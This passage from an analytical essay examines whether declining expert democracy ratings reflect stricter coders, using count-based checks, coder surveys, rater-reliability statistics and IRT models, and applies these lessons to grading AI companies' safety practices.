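So revisions did not cause the decline, but they are only weak evidence on whether coders became stricter. Revising old scores takes effort, and people are often reluctant to correct their own mistakes. A coder whose standards have risen may apply them only to the new year, which would create the false decline that Little and Meng worry about.

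Knutsen and colleagues also question whether the timing fits the media explanation. Ten-year falls in V-Dem's scores started to become more common around 2000, years before the surge of academic articles. That makes it harder to attribute the falling scores to the articles, although it doesn't rule out an influence from news coverage.

### Freedom House's reply: rights fell while elections held up

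In *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* (2024), Yana Gorokhovskaia, a research director at Freedom House, defends its scores differently, by separating them by subject. Scores for the electoral process barely changed after 2005, and rose slightly until 2015. Scores for freedom of expression, the rule of law and freedom of association fell considerably. Freedom House's analysts therefore roughly agree with Little and Meng about elections.

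She gives examples of how counts can mislead about what they leave out. The independent Russian press now exists only abroad, but 31 journalists were killed in Russia before 2010 and six afterwards, which looks like an improvement. In Nicaragua, the government oversaw the closure of 20 independent news outlets in 2021 and seized newspapers' ink and paper, and Freedom House gave the country 0 out of 4 for media freedom. The counts of journalists murdered there (two since 1993) and in prison (two when she wrote) don't reflect this.

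Gorokhovskaia also argues that failed attacks on democracy do harm. Jair Bolsonaro lost Brazil's 2022 presidential election, which counts as a sign of healthy democracy if democracy is measured by incumbent defeats, but violence followed his loss.

She adds that Freedom House changes a score only after a real-world change has had demonstrable effects, so announcements and draft laws don't count. Freedom House has published the reason for each score change since its 2018 edition. In 2022, 72% of its analysts were outside the United States, so they are less exposed to American politics than critics might assume.

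These rules make it hard for an analyst to lower a score because of a bad mood. They do less to prevent the bias in Little and Meng's news example, because analysts can only act on events they hear about. If journalists uncover more abuses, more abuses will meet Freedom House's standard of evidence, even if governments commit no more than before.

### Predicting the expert scores from facts

Weitzel and colleagues tried to avoid the weaknesses of Little and Meng's index by having a computer calculate how much weight to give each fact. They collected 26 observable facts about each of 167 countries, such as parties' vote shares, the extent of suffrage and whether power had changed hands. Two of the four researchers, John Gerring and Daniel Pemstein, also signed V-Dem's reply.

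They then trained a random forest, a program that combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts countries by a series of questions, such as whether more than one party competes, and then predicts a score. They trained it only on scores for years before 2000, so that it would learn how experts had turned facts into scores before talk of democratic decline became common. It then predicted the scores for 2000 to 2022 from the facts alone. If experts had become stricter, the actual scores should fall below the predictions.

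| Year | V-Dem actual | V-Dem predicted | Polity actual | Polity predicted | Freedom House actual | Freedom House predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.657 | 0.653 | 0.541 | 0.563 |
| 2012 | 0.531 | 0.533 | 0.700 | 0.693 | 0.565 | 0.633 |
| 2018 | 0.521 | 0.550 | 0.705 | 0.705 | 0.550 | 0.651 |
| 2022 | 0.494 | 0.542 | no data | 0.688 | 0.526 | 0.641 |

The predicted global average for V-Dem was within 0.01 of the actual average every year until 2012. The actual average then fell while the predicted average kept rising until 2017, and by 2022 the gap was 0.048. After 2017 the predicted average fell from 0.553 to 0.542, less than a third of the fall in the actual average since its peak. Most of the actual averages are within the predictions' margin of error, so the gap is uncertain.

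Freedom House's scores fit much worse. The gap grew from about 0.02 in 2005 to 0.115 in 2022. Freedom House changed its method around its 2006 edition, when it reworded questions and increased its analysts from 14 to 23. In a separate test, the scores also diverged sharply in the early 1990s, around the time that Raymond Gastil, who had coded the whole index alone for many years, left the project. These divergences look more like the result of panel turnover and changed questions than of a gradual change in the coders' mood. Weitzel and colleagues conclude that Freedom House's index is probably not reliable for measuring change over time.

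They also tested whether their method can predict downturns at all. Trained on earlier periods of democratic growth, it correctly predicted the declines between the world wars and in the 1970s. A longer article on the method, *Measuring electoral democracy with observables* (2026), describes it as cheap and easy to update.

But a model trained on expert scores can reproduce the experts' biases. If experts before 2000 overrated countries that held regular elections, the model will overrate them too. A constant bias like this has little effect on the trend. A bigger problem arises if the relationship between the facts changes. Suppose that before 2000, countries with competitive elections nearly always had a free press. The model would learn to give high scores for competitive elections, partly because of the free press that came with them. If leaders now hold such elections while censoring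 the press, the model will keep giving high scores when experts would rightly give lower ones.

V-Dem's coders also assigned the training scores in hindsight, rating most of the twentieth century during the 2010s. If they were pessimistic about every period, the model learned that pessimism too. The comparison can therefore detect only pessimism that affects recent years more than earlier ones.

Weitzel and colleagues reply that serious attacks on the press should eventually show up in election results, and Little and Meng make much the same argument. But if a leader cheats to make up for lost popularity, the results may not change. The gap between expert scores and countable facts after 2012 could therefore be due either to coders becoming stricter or to leaders undermining democracy more subtly.

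### What both sides now accept

In their rejoinder, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng point out that none of their critics disputes their central finding, that electoral competition has not declined on average. They accept that their counts capture only part of democracy, and that counts of civil liberties might have shown a decline. Both sides agree that democracy has declined in some countries and that the global fall in the expert scores is modest.

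The disagreement is also too broad to settle by arguing about a few countries. Little and Meng calculate that if experts wrongly lowered the scores of ten of the world's roughly 200 countries by a fifth of the scale, the global average would fall by only 0.01. By the same arithmetic, experts would have to make errors of that size in 37 countries to produce V-Dem's whole fall since 2012.

They still disagree about the burden of proof. Knutsen and colleagues think the balance of evidence clearly shows a global decline in democracy. Little and Meng want stronger evidence before anyone concludes this, and ask why leaders who have supposedly weakened people's rights aren't staying in power longer. One possible answer is that voters punish them. Little and Meng also maintain that no test of coders published by then, including a survey of experts on American democracy, directly measures a bias that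 changes over time.

Knutsen and colleagues are less convincing when they call the sharp distinction between facts and judgments a false dichotomy, because V-Dem's own codebook separates factual variables, which its staff code, from those that need experts. They are more convincing about what countable facts can prove. Stable elections are good evidence against a general collapse of democracy but poor evidence about censorship, the area where the experts report that democracy has declined most.

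The philosopher Sharon Crasnow thinks the two sides use "objective" in different ways. Crasnow (2025), in *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science*, separates three meanings. A person can be objective by being detached, a method by being reliable, and a measure by representing the world accurately. Replacing experts with counts helps with detachment, but it doesn't ensure that the result measures democracy.

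She proposes "coherence objectivity", which judges a measure by how well its use fits with the rest of scientific practice. Her model is the history of measuring temperature. Scientists began with the unreliable feeling of heat, used it to develop thermometers, and then used thermometers to correct the feeling. In the same way, researchers can start with imperfect democracy scores and improve them by comparing them with facts, theories and other measures.

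This sensibly describes how the dispute has made progress. Weitzel and colleagues used expert scores to raise doubts about one of the expert indices. But the standard can mislead, because measures with the same bias also fit together well, as V-Dem's and Freedom House's might. Coherence is more reassuring when the measures could easily have disagreed.

### Countable facts about AI companies

An AI index could make the same comparison by publishing a few countable facts beside its reviewers' grades. It could record whether a company published a safety report before releasing a model, how many days outside testers had with the model, and whether the company kept its commitments to pause development under certain conditions. The first measure would have shown that xAI released Grok 4 without the usual safety report. But a company can do well on all three measures while its safety work gets worse.

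| Count | How the substance can weaken | A more informative count |
|---|---|---|
| Safety report published before release | The report leaves out tests that went badly, or describes an earlier version of the model | Share of promised tests whose results appear in the report |
| Days of access for outside testers | Testers get a weaker version, or can't publish without the company's permission | Days with the version that the company released, and whether testers could publish freely |
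| Pause commitments kept | The company rewrites the commitment so that it is almost impossible to break | Number of commitments weakened or removed since the last edition |

Pause commitments are the clearest example of how countable facts can mislead. An index that records whether a company has a pause policy would show yes both before and after Anthropic weakened its promise to pause into a promise to consider pausing. An index that counts broken promises would make the change look harmless or even helpful, since a company can hardly break a promise to consider something. The same index would record no further broken promises by a company that had abandoned all its promises.

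Suppose a company publishes a safety report before each of two releases. The first report includes results for all eight promised tests, but the second includes results for only five. Outside testers get 15 days with the finished model before the first release and 20 days with an early version before the second. Between the releases, the company changes its promise from "will pause" to "will consider pausing". By simple counts, the company still publishes reports and keeps its promises, and it gives testers more time than before, but reviewers lower its grade from B to C.

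The more informative counts fall along with the grade, so the lower grade doesn't mean that the reviewers became stricter. Someone who saw only the simple counts might wrongly conclude that they had. The informative counts aren't a permanent solution, though, because companies can adapt to them, as dishonest election officials can adapt to tests of the digits in vote counts. For example, a company could promise to run only tests that its model is sure to pass, and then publish all the results.

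China's perfect score shows how an index could overrate companies that disclose little. If an index averages only the facts it can find, a company that discloses four favorable facts out of 12 gets full marks. Counting the eight missing facts as failures would lower its score to 0.33, but that confuses secrecy with bad practice. It would be more honest to publish the range from 0.33 to 1, because the width of the range shows readers how much is unknown.

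AI researchers also lack the amount of data that made the democracy comparison possible. Weitzel and colleagues could train their model on 167 countries over up to a century. The AI Safety Index has had four editions and has never graded more than nine companies. It has therefore produced at most 36 overall grades, which is far too few to learn how reviewers turn facts into grades.

AI risk also has no good equivalent of an election defeat. Little and Meng could argue that successful attacks on democracy should help incumbents win elections. Weak safety practice should eventually cause accidents, but the worst ones may be rare and come too late to be useful. Companies often learn of incidents first and may keep them quiet. The number of reported incidents also depends on how many people use a company's models and how closely journalists watch the company.

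### What agreement and divergence would prove

If grades and counts both fall, stricter reviewers probably don't fully explain the lower grades. But this is strong evidence only if the grades and counts are reasonably independent. In the AI Safety Index, reviewers grade from a file of evidence that includes many countable facts, so some agreement is inevitable. Organisers can also create agreement by choosing the counts after seeing the grades, so they should choose the counts in advance.

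Grades might fall while counts hold steady for at least three reasons. The reviewers may have become stricter, the company may have weakened its practices in ways the counts miss, or its models may have become more dangerous while its practices stayed the same. Similar falls for every company on every question suggest a change in standards or a general rise in danger. A fall for one company on one question, with a documented reason such as a rewritten policy, is more likely to reflect a real change, though this isn't certain, because reviewers hear more about the failings of famous companies.

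If counts fall while grades hold steady, the reviewers may be too lenient or may have missed the change. The count may also have become a poor measure of safety practice. A company that replaces 20 days of outside testing before release with permanent access for the same testers would score lower on a count of pre-release testing days, but its safety practice could well have improved.

When neither the expert scores nor the counts change, there has probably been no large decline in the things being counted, such as the publication of reports. This is somewhat reassuring about the companies' practice, but the danger can still grow as the models become more capable.

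## Surveys and experiments on the coders themselves

When expert scores and countable facts diverge, researchers can study the experts to find out why. Little and Meng suspect that coders are gloomy about democracy in general and that this gloom lowers the ratings they give to particular countries. A survey can check the first claim fairly easily, but the second is causal, so testing it properly takes an experiment.

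### An experiment on V-Dem's coders

Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, did both with V-Dem's own coders. They attached a five-minute survey to the 2024 round of coding, and 334 of the 1,681 eligible experts (about 20%) filled it in. Each of its four questions had five possible answers, from a substantial decline to a substantial increase:

- how democracy around the world had changed over the past decade;
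- how democracy in the expert's main country had changed over the past decade;
- how restaurant quality in that country had changed over the past decade;
- how democracy around the world would change over the next decade.

The experts were certainly gloomy. 88% thought that global democracy had declined, and 68% expected it to decline in the coming decade.

For the experiment, the researchers randomised the question order. About half of the experts answered the question about the world's past decade first, and the rest answered the two questions about their own country first. If thinking about global decline makes experts gloomier about their own country, the first group should rate their countries lower. The researchers included the restaurant question to check whether the gloom spreads to subjects unrelated to democracy.

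In the results, 0 stands for a substantial decline and 1 for a substantial increase, so adjacent answers are 0.25 apart.

| Question | Own country first | World first | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy in own country | 0.35 | 0.31 | -0.04 | -0.11 to 0.02 |
| Restaurants in own country | 0.71 | 0.63 | -0.08 | -0.14 to -0.02 |

The difference is about a sixth of a step for democracy, which chance could easily explain, and about a third of a step for restaurants, which chance is unlikely to explain. Marquardt and colleagues take this as a sign that a gloomy thought can affect experts' views of other things without affecting their views of their own subject.

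### How much the experiment can rule out

The restaurant result doesn't support that reading very well. One effect is statistically clear and the other isn't, but the gap between them is only 0.04, with an interval from -0.04 to 0.12, so the order of the questions may have had the same effect on both answers.

Another possible explanation is that the experts gave gloomier answers later in the survey. Their answers about the world averaged 0.20 when that question came first and 0.16 when it came after the questions about their own country. All three questions therefore got slightly gloomier answers when they came later, although only the restaurant difference is statistically clear. A third group that started with a question on a neutral subject would have shown whether thinking about global democracy affected the answers.

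The sample was also too small to detect a small effect reliably. An experiment of this size would detect a true difference of 0.05, a fifth of a step, only about a third of the time, but it would detect a difference of 0.10 almost nine times out of ten.

Question order is also a weak treatment, as Anne Meng pointed out to the researchers. It gives the experts no new information. People who have read about democratic decline for years, and have just finished coding for V-Dem, probably have the subject in mind whichever question comes first. If pessimism had already lowered everyone's ratings, the experiment would show almost no difference between the two groups.

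The average effect is small, but it may also be larger among the most pessimistic experts. Experts who thought that global democracy had declined substantially rated their own country about 0.08 lower when they answered the global question first. In that group, answers about the world and about the expert's own country were also nearly twice as closely related. Neither result meets the researchers' preregistered standard of significance. The comparison is also imperfect because half of the experts gave their view of the world only after rating their own country.

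Participation was voluntary, which matters more for the 88% figure than for the experiment, because the researchers randomised the order among those who took part. Volunteers were no more likely than other coders to cover countries in decline or to have recorded large falls. But nobody knows what the 80% of coders who did not take part think about global democracy.

Five of the six researchers had signed V-Dem's reply to Little and Meng, so they had a stake in the result. As precautions, the team registered most of its analyses in advance and got comments on the design from Little and Meng. Their conclusion that concerns about cognitive biases "may be overblown" still goes further than the experiment supports. The experiment makes a large immediate effect unlikely, which is somewhat reassuring because the survey asked for quick impressions, and these are probably easier to sway than ratings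 against V-Dem's detailed criteria. But it is poor evidence about the effect of ten years of gloomy news.

### Do gloomier experts record larger falls?

Marquardt and colleagues also compared the experts' answers with their actual coding. They calculated how much each expert's ratings of their main country had changed between 2012 and 2023, on a scale where -1 is a fall from the top grade to the bottom and 1 is the reverse. They then estimated, in simplified form:

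*change in rating = b × perceived trend + country effect + indicator effect + error*

Because of the country effect, the comparison is mostly between experts on the same country. If *b* is 0.1, an expert who sees a substantial increase in democracy records a change 0.1 higher than a colleague who sees a substantial decline. The researchers estimated *b* for three sets of indicators. The third set contains eight vague or complex indicators, which they thought pessimism was most likely to affect.

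| Expert's view of | All indicators | Liberal democracy indicators | Eight vague indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own country, past decade | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| World, past decade | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| World, next decade | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Experts' coding is more closely related to their views of their own country than to their views of the world, as it should be if they rely mainly on local knowledge. But the link between their coding and their views of the world's past decade is stronger for vaguer indicators, as Little and Meng's explanation would predict.

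To show how much coders' pessimism matters, the researchers simulated panels with different mixes of opinion. The predicted change on the liberal democracy indicators was -0.03 with the mix they had surveyed and 0.04 with a panel as optimistic about the world as the real one is pessimistic. They describe this as a difference of roughly 3% of the scale and conclude that pessimism plays a minor role at most.

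The effect should be compared with the average change in the ratings rather than with the length of the scale, because hardly any ratings move from one end to the other. The average change that experts coded on these indicators was only -0.03. On the scale from 0 to 1, the average expert put the global trend at 0.18, which is 0.32 below the neutral answer of 0.5. Multiplying 0.32 by the *b* of 0.09 gives 0.029. If pessimism about the world caused the whole correlation, a neutral panel would therefore have recorded almost no average decline. For the eight vague indicators, the same calculation gives 0.038, against an average change of -0.04.

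Marquardt and colleagues also argue that differences between countries and indicators are much larger than the effect of experts' outlook. That is true of a single rating, but a global average largely cancels out those differences without removing a shift that experts share.

Even so, the correlation does not show that pessimism biases experts' coding. Suppose Ana and Ben both code judicial independence in the same country. Ana lowers her rating because she has followed a series of dismissals in the provincial courts, while Ben, who missed them, leaves his unchanged. When the survey arrives, Ana still has the dismissals in mind and answers that democracy around the world has declined substantially, while Ben answers that it has declined slightly. Ana is the more pessimistic of the two, but her view of the world did not affect her rating, which is more accurate than Ben's.

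The experts finished their coding before they took the survey, so this order of events is plausible. The estimates for views of the world also don't control for experts' views of their own country, so they can't be used to distinguish Ana from someone whose gloom came first. A neutral panel may not be the right standard of comparison either, because if democracy really declined, well-informed experts would not be neutral about it.

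A weak correlation does not prove that there is no bias. The estimate of *b* comes from differences between coders, so it would not change if they all became stricter by the same amount.

### Are coders gloomier than their colleagues?

Pessimism could also enter an index through the choice of experts, if the people who agree to rate democracy are those who worry about it most. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, regularly emails about 10,000 political scientists at American universities, and 500 to 1,000 of them usually respond. Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues (2024), in *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, used 19 waves of these surveys, which began in 2017, to look for signs of the bias that Little and Meng describe.

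The first test compared people who answered often with people who answered once or twice. If worry motivated people to take part, the frequent respondents should have given more pessimistic ratings, but they did not.

They then looked at Twitter, where experts might absorb or spread alarming news. In October 2022, experts who did not use Twitter rated American democracy at 65 out of 100 on average. Users who did not regularly post about American democracy averaged 68, and those who posted about it at least weekly averaged 66. The frequent posters were gloomier than other users about the next five and ten years, but not significantly gloomier than non-users.

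The comparison most relevant to V-Dem was made in the summer of 2023 among 544 experts, of whom 60 had been invited to code for V-Dem and 44 had accepted. The invited experts gave higher average ratings than the others to 12 of 13 countries, all but Turkey. Experts who were willing to code gave higher average ratings than the unwilling to all 13. Most of these differences could be due to chance, and only about 30 invited experts rated each country other than the United States. Still, the differences are in the opposite direction from what we would expect if V-Dem attracted pessimists.

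Experts also rated American democracy about 10 points higher than the general public did, and the gap did not shrink between 2017 and 2023. The stable gap could mean that neither group changed, or that both became gloomier together. The public's standards can change too, as when Republicans became much more worried about election fraud after the 2020 election.

The experts seemed to judge each question on its merits. Bright Line Watch asks experts and the public whether the United States meets 30 democratic standards, such as honest vote counting and fairly drawn districts. The share of experts who thought it fully or mostly did ranged from 9% to 90% depending on the standard, while the share of the public ranged only from 15% to 56%. Many members of the public may apply a general impression of American democracy to every standard.

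These comparisons are good evidence that V-Dem's coders and outspoken experts are not unusually pessimistic for political scientists. But Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues acknowledge that the whole discipline could have become too pessimistic and that their data might not reveal it. The surveys also began five years after V-Dem's global average peaked, so they can't show how experts' standards changed in the years when the decline began.

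### Does it matter who rates, and when?

Coders' backgrounds can affect their ratings even when their standards stay the same. In *National Identity and Democracy Ratings*, Bush and Platas (2024) asked Ugandan and foreign experts to rate Uganda on Freedom House's 25 questions. Of the 220 people they invited, 118 answered at least part of the survey. The Ugandans rated their country about 11 points higher on the 100-point scale than the foreign experts did.

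The gap between the foreign experts' scores and the Ugandans' is large enough to affect policy. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, requires a civil liberties score above 25. The foreign experts gave Uganda an average of 26, which barely passes, while the Ugandans gave it an average of 34.

Bush and Platas also asked both groups to rate invented situations. In one, a voter plans to support a party that has campaigned freely for a change of policy. Foreign experts rated this 3.3 out of 4 for freedom and Ugandans only 2.5, so the Ugandans weren't simply more lenient. If they apply a stricter standard in general, the two groups' views of Uganda differ more than the 11-point gap suggests. The groups follow different news sources and may also have different ideas of what a free election involves.

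Bush and Platas compared the ratings that nationals and foreigners gave the same countries in V-Dem's data. Nationals were more positive on 43 of 71 indicators, more negative on 14, and not clearly different on the other 14. Nationals' overall democracy scores were about seven points higher in an initial comparison, but the gap disappeared in comparisons within countries.

The direction of the difference may also depend on the country. Bush and Platas found that nationals gave rich countries higher overall scores than foreigners did, and gave poor countries somewhat lower ones. An organiser therefore can't correct for nationality by subtracting the same number for every country.

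Even a stable difference like this can create a false trend when the panel's membership changes. If an index averages five experts' ratings of Uganda, replacing a typical foreigner with a typical Ugandan raises the score by about 2.2 points. Freedom House's review meetings might reduce such a difference, but Bush and Platas's survey had no equivalent step.

When a coder makes a rating may also matter. A coder who rates a country's 2015 after a coup in 2020 may see warning signs that nobody noticed at the time. *Hindsight bias in expert surveys* looks for this effect in V-Dem's individual ratings and finds that coders disagree significantly more about the periods before major democratic crises. Hindsight bias could explain this if the later crisis influences some coders more than others. But those periods may also be harder to judge, which would increase disagreement without any bias.

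If hindsight does lower the ratings of those earlier years, the fall during the crisis looks smaller than it was. Coder bias can therefore hide a decline as well as create the appearance of one.

Nils Weidmann's *Recent Events and the Coding of Cross-national Indicators* (2024) examines whether recent events have a similar influence. V-Dem keeps timestamps, so researchers can compare ratings of the same past year entered before and after a dramatic event. Coppedge and colleagues refer V-Dem users to Tetteh and Edgell (2024) for a detailed analysis of the more general question of whether errors that change over time are plausible.

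### Psychiatrists who disagree about chatbots

Experts on AI safety can disagree at least as much as experts on democracy. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction. The answers came from four language models, and the psychiatrists didn't know which model had written each one. After a 90-minute training session, they rated every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy and the severity of potential harm.

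The pooled reliability of a single rater was 0.269, so about 27% of the variation in ratings reflected differences between the answers and the rest came from the raters. Researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. Reliability was lowest, at 0.087, for ratings of whether an answer made the chatbot's limits clear.

Much of the disagreement followed the psychiatrists' professional outlook. The most lenient, whose average rating was 4.19, asked first whether an answer could hurt someone. The second (3.76) cared most about whether the person would seek help. The strictest (3.64) stressed the user's culture and circumstances, and wanted chatbots to state that they were AI and not professionals. Few did, so this psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 on how clearly they stated their limits. The most lenient psychiatrist thought it was enough for an answer to suggest professional help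 and not claim to be therapy.

The psychiatrists disagreed partly because they used different thresholds, but they were also measuring somewhat different things. One was looking for an explicit statement and the other for appropriate conduct. More training might have made their grades agree, but only if one of them had given up a defensible view. They disagreed most about answers that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, where a mistake could do the most harm.

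Averaging helps less than one might hope. If a single rater has reliability *r*, the average of *k* similar raters has reliability

*kr / (1 + (k - 1)r)*

With *r* at 0.269, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.525, which matches what Jafari and colleagues found. The average of seven raters, the size of the AI Safety Index's panel, would have a reliability of about 0.72. Another seven psychiatrists from the same pool would then probably give similar averages, but those averages could still be wrong, or might not correspond to any one view of good care.

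Three psychiatrists are too few to show how much the profession disagrees. Reliability also depends on how much the cases differ. If most of the chatbot answers were of similar quality, even small disagreements would make up a large share of the variation. AI companies probably differ more than these answers did, so reviewers of companies may agree more. Organisers can find out by calculating the same statistic from their reviewers' grades, and could publish it without revealing who gave which grade.

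### An experiment for reviewers of AI companies

An AI index could run a version of V-Dem's experiment with a stronger treatment and actual grades as the outcome. It could randomly vary three things.

| What varies | How | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| News before grading | Some reviewers read alarming articles about AI in general, others read reassuring ones | Whether general mood affects grades |
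| Company names | Each reviewer grades some companies with the names removed and others with the names shown | Whether reputation affects grades |
| Order of companies | Each reviewer gets a different random order | Whether one company's file changes the standard for the next |

Reviewers of AI companies probably read alarming news every week, so one more alarming article may have no more effect than V-Dem's question order did. Reassuring articles are more likely to differ from what they usually read, so it is better to compare alarming articles with reassuring ones than with no articles. The articles also shouldn't contain facts about the graded companies or their models, because reviewers who learn that a model has become more dangerous ought to lower the grade if the index measures practice relative to danger.

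Companies' identities are harder to hide in company files than in chatbot answers. A specialist will recognise Anthropic's safety policy from its vocabulary, so the organiser would have to rewrite the evidence in a standard format. After grading each file, reviewers could guess which company it describes. If most guess correctly, finding no difference between the grades for named and unnamed files would be weak evidence that knowing the company doesn't affect grading.

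A panel of seven is too small for the news experiment. Suppose reviewers' average grades typically differ by 0.5 points because some reviewers are stricter. With four reviewers in one group and three in the other, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the news moved grades by about 1.1 points, more than a full letter. The organiser would need about 100 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.2 points. It could recruit researchers and policy staff from outside the panel and have each grade only two or three companies.

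Seven reviewers can detect a smaller effect if the organiser compares each reviewer's grades with and without company names. If each reviewer grades about half of nine companies without names and the rest with names, differences in strictness largely cancel out. With the same 0.5 points of remaining variation in individual grades, the experiment could detect an average effect of about 0.35 points, roughly the step from a B to a B-. But names may help one company and hurt another, which would bring the average close to zero. Detecting the effect on a single company would again take more reviewers.

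Randomising the order of the files takes almost no extra work, since reviewers have to read them in some order anyway. An organiser could start doing it in the official grading with the next edition. It would also stop one company from always having the advantage or disadvantage of being read first.

Organisers could also collect observational data by asking reviewers how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, as surveys of AI experts already do. If pessimistic reviewers gave lower grades, the result would be as ambiguous as V-Dem's correlation, because the companies' conduct may be what made those reviewers pessimistic. Asking before reviewers open the files would at least keep the grading from influencing their answers.

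If alarming news did lower grades by 0.2 points, the experiment would show that reviewers are susceptible to it, but not that it caused a particular fall between two editions. To establish that, the organiser would also need to know how much the reviewers' exposure to such news had changed, and whether the effect of one article fades or builds up over a year. Researchers with no stake in the index should analyse the results, and the organiser should commit in advance to publishing them.

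## Statistical models that correct for differences between coders

An experiment can show that coders use different standards, but the organiser still has to combine their grades into a score. A plain average treats a 3 from a strict coder the same as a 3 from a lenient one. V-Dem's item response theory (IRT) model corrects for differences between coders, but it can't correct for a change in standards that all coders share.

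### From perception to grade

Pemstein and colleagues build the model in two steps. First, a coder perceives the latent trait with some error:

*perceived value = z + error*

The true value for one country in one year is *z*, on a scale where most cases lie between about -2 and 2. The coder compares the value they perceive with their own thresholds and reports the grade whose thresholds lie on either side of that value.

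A question with four grades has three thresholds. Carla's are at -1, 0 and 1, and David's are at -0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. If both correctly perceive a case at 0.3, Carla gives it the third grade, because 0.3 lies between 0 and 1, while David gives it the second, because it lies between -0.5 and 0.5. If David replaces Carla on a panel of five, the average falls by 0.2 of a grade although the case has not changed.

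Because coders make errors, the model gives each grade a probability:

*Pr(grade k) = F((τₖ - z) / σ) - F((τₖ₋₁ - z) / σ)*

- *τₖ* is the coder's upper threshold for grade *k*, and *τₖ₋₁* is the lower one. The lowest grade has no lower limit and the highest has no upper limit.
- *σ* is the size of the coder's typical error.
- *F* gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number, so *F*(0) is 0.5.

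The first term is the probability that the coder perceives a value below the grade's upper threshold. Subtracting the probability of a value below the lower threshold leaves the probability of landing in between. For the case at 0.3, the formula gives:

| Coder | First grade | Second | Third | Fourth | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla, typical error 1 | 10% | 29% | 38% | 24% | 2.76 |
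| Carla, typical error 0.5 | 0% | 27% | 64% | 8% | 2.80 |
| David, typical error 1 | 21% | 37% | 31% | 12% | 2.32 |

V-Dem usually writes the formula with *β* = 1/*σ*, called the coder's discrimination, and divides the thresholds by *σ*. The model uses *β* to measure a coder's reliability, and a coder whose *β* is near 0 gives grades that are almost pure noise.

The model estimates each coder's thresholds from cases that several coders have rated. If David often gives a 2 where Carla gives a 3, the model estimates higher thresholds for David, and their grades for this case no longer conflict. Leaving errors aside, Carla's 3 places the case between 0 and 1 and David's 2 places it between -0.5 and 0.5, so both are right if it lies between 0 and 0.5. Two coders who shared Carla's thresholds and both gave a 3 would have placed it only between 0 and 1.

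### The model's starting assumptions

Most V-Dem coders rate only one country, so the ratings often provide little information about how coders for different countries compare. In the 2016 data on political killings, about 4% of countries shared no coder with any other country, as Marquardt and Pemstein report in *IRT Models for Expert-Coded Panel Data* (2018). The model fills such gaps with priors, which are starting assumptions that it revises where the ratings provide evidence.

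The prior on thresholds has three levels. *N(m, s)* stands for a bell curve with centre *m* and spread *s*, and the thresholds are the ones already divided by *σ*:

- *coder's threshold ~ N(average for coders of the same country, 0.2)*
- *country average ~ N(world average, 0.2)*
- *world average ~ N(0, 6)*

Because the spread of 6 is wide, the ratings largely determine where the average thresholds lie. The narrow spread of 0.2 reflects a belief that coders' standards differ, but not enormously. Pemstein and colleagues chose 0.2 after a lot of experimentation and call it "somewhat arbitrary".

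Clustering coders by country helps when a coder uses only part of the scale. Someone who rates a peaceful country may never give the two lowest grades, so that person's ratings can't show where the threshold between them lies. The model then estimates the threshold from the ratings of other coders in the same group. If one of them is a bridge coder, who also rates a second country, those additional ratings improve the estimates for the rest of the group.

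The prior on the trait is:

*z ~ N(average grade for the case, 1)*

V-Dem's model starts from the coders' average grade, weighted by how confident they said they were and then rescaled. This starting point is close to a plain average, and the model moves away from it where the ratings show that coders applied different standards. Centring every case on 0 is more common, but when V-Dem tried this, it pulled countries with few shared coders towards the middle of the scale. The Netherlands, for example, received a lower estimate for 2013-2014 than for the years before, even though 2013-2014 was the only period in which every coder agreed that there were no political killings.

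The prior matters less as the number of coders grows. If coders' perceptions could be observed directly and every coder had a *β* of 1, the estimate would be the unweighted average of those perceptions and the prior's centre, so with five coders the prior would have a sixth of the weight. In practice it has more, because a grade is only a rough measure of what a coder perceives.

V-Dem also combines consecutive years into a single observation when no coder changes a rating. Several northern European countries have had perfect scores from every coder since the Second World War. If the model counted each of those years separately, it would treat one easy judgment as decades of independent agreement and greatly overestimate the coders' reliability.

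### When the model beats an average

The true level of political killings in Russia under Stalin is unknown, so real data can't show whether the model's estimates are more accurate than averages. On V-Dem's actual ratings, the six IRT models that Marquardt and Pemstein tried had correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 with the plain average. Departing from the average is easiest to justify where a coder seems to have made a mistake. One expert gave Russia its best scores for the Stalin years, and the models that estimate each coder's reliability gave this expert little weight.

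To test accuracy, Marquardt and Pemstein simulated coders whose true values and thresholds they knew. They used the average ratings on political killings as the true values and kept V-Dem's real pattern of who rated which country. They combined three levels of variation in reliability with seven patterns of threshold differences, and simulated each of the 21 combinations three times.

The published article graphs the results, but Marquardt and Pemstein's 2017 draft of *IRT models for expert-coded panel data* gives the numbers. The table shows the mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimates and the truth. An error of 0.36 means estimates were typically off by 0.6, on a scale where cases typically lie 1 away from the average. Both models in the table also estimate reliability.

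| How the simulated coders differed | Plain average | Model with one strictness level per coder | Model with separate thresholds, like V-Dem's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Moderately in thresholds and reliability | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Strongly in reliability only | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Strongly in thresholds and reliability | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Extremely in overall strictness only | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.91 |

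In the simulations, the average was slightly more accurate than the V-Dem type of model when coders were alike, and about as accurate when they differed moderately. When coders differed strongly in reliability, the model's error was about 40% lower than the average's, whether or not their thresholds also differed strongly. But about 18% of the simulated coders with strong differences in reliability graded backwards, giving higher grades to worse cases, and real panels of experts probably contain few such people.

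In the last row, the V-Dem type of model did worse than the average. Its 95% intervals contained the true value only about 61% of the time. The model with one strictness level per coder did much better, because it matched how the coders differed. Marquardt and Pemstein consider this condition unlikely, since coders' shifts in strictness were often larger than the distance from the middle of the scale to its outermost threshold.

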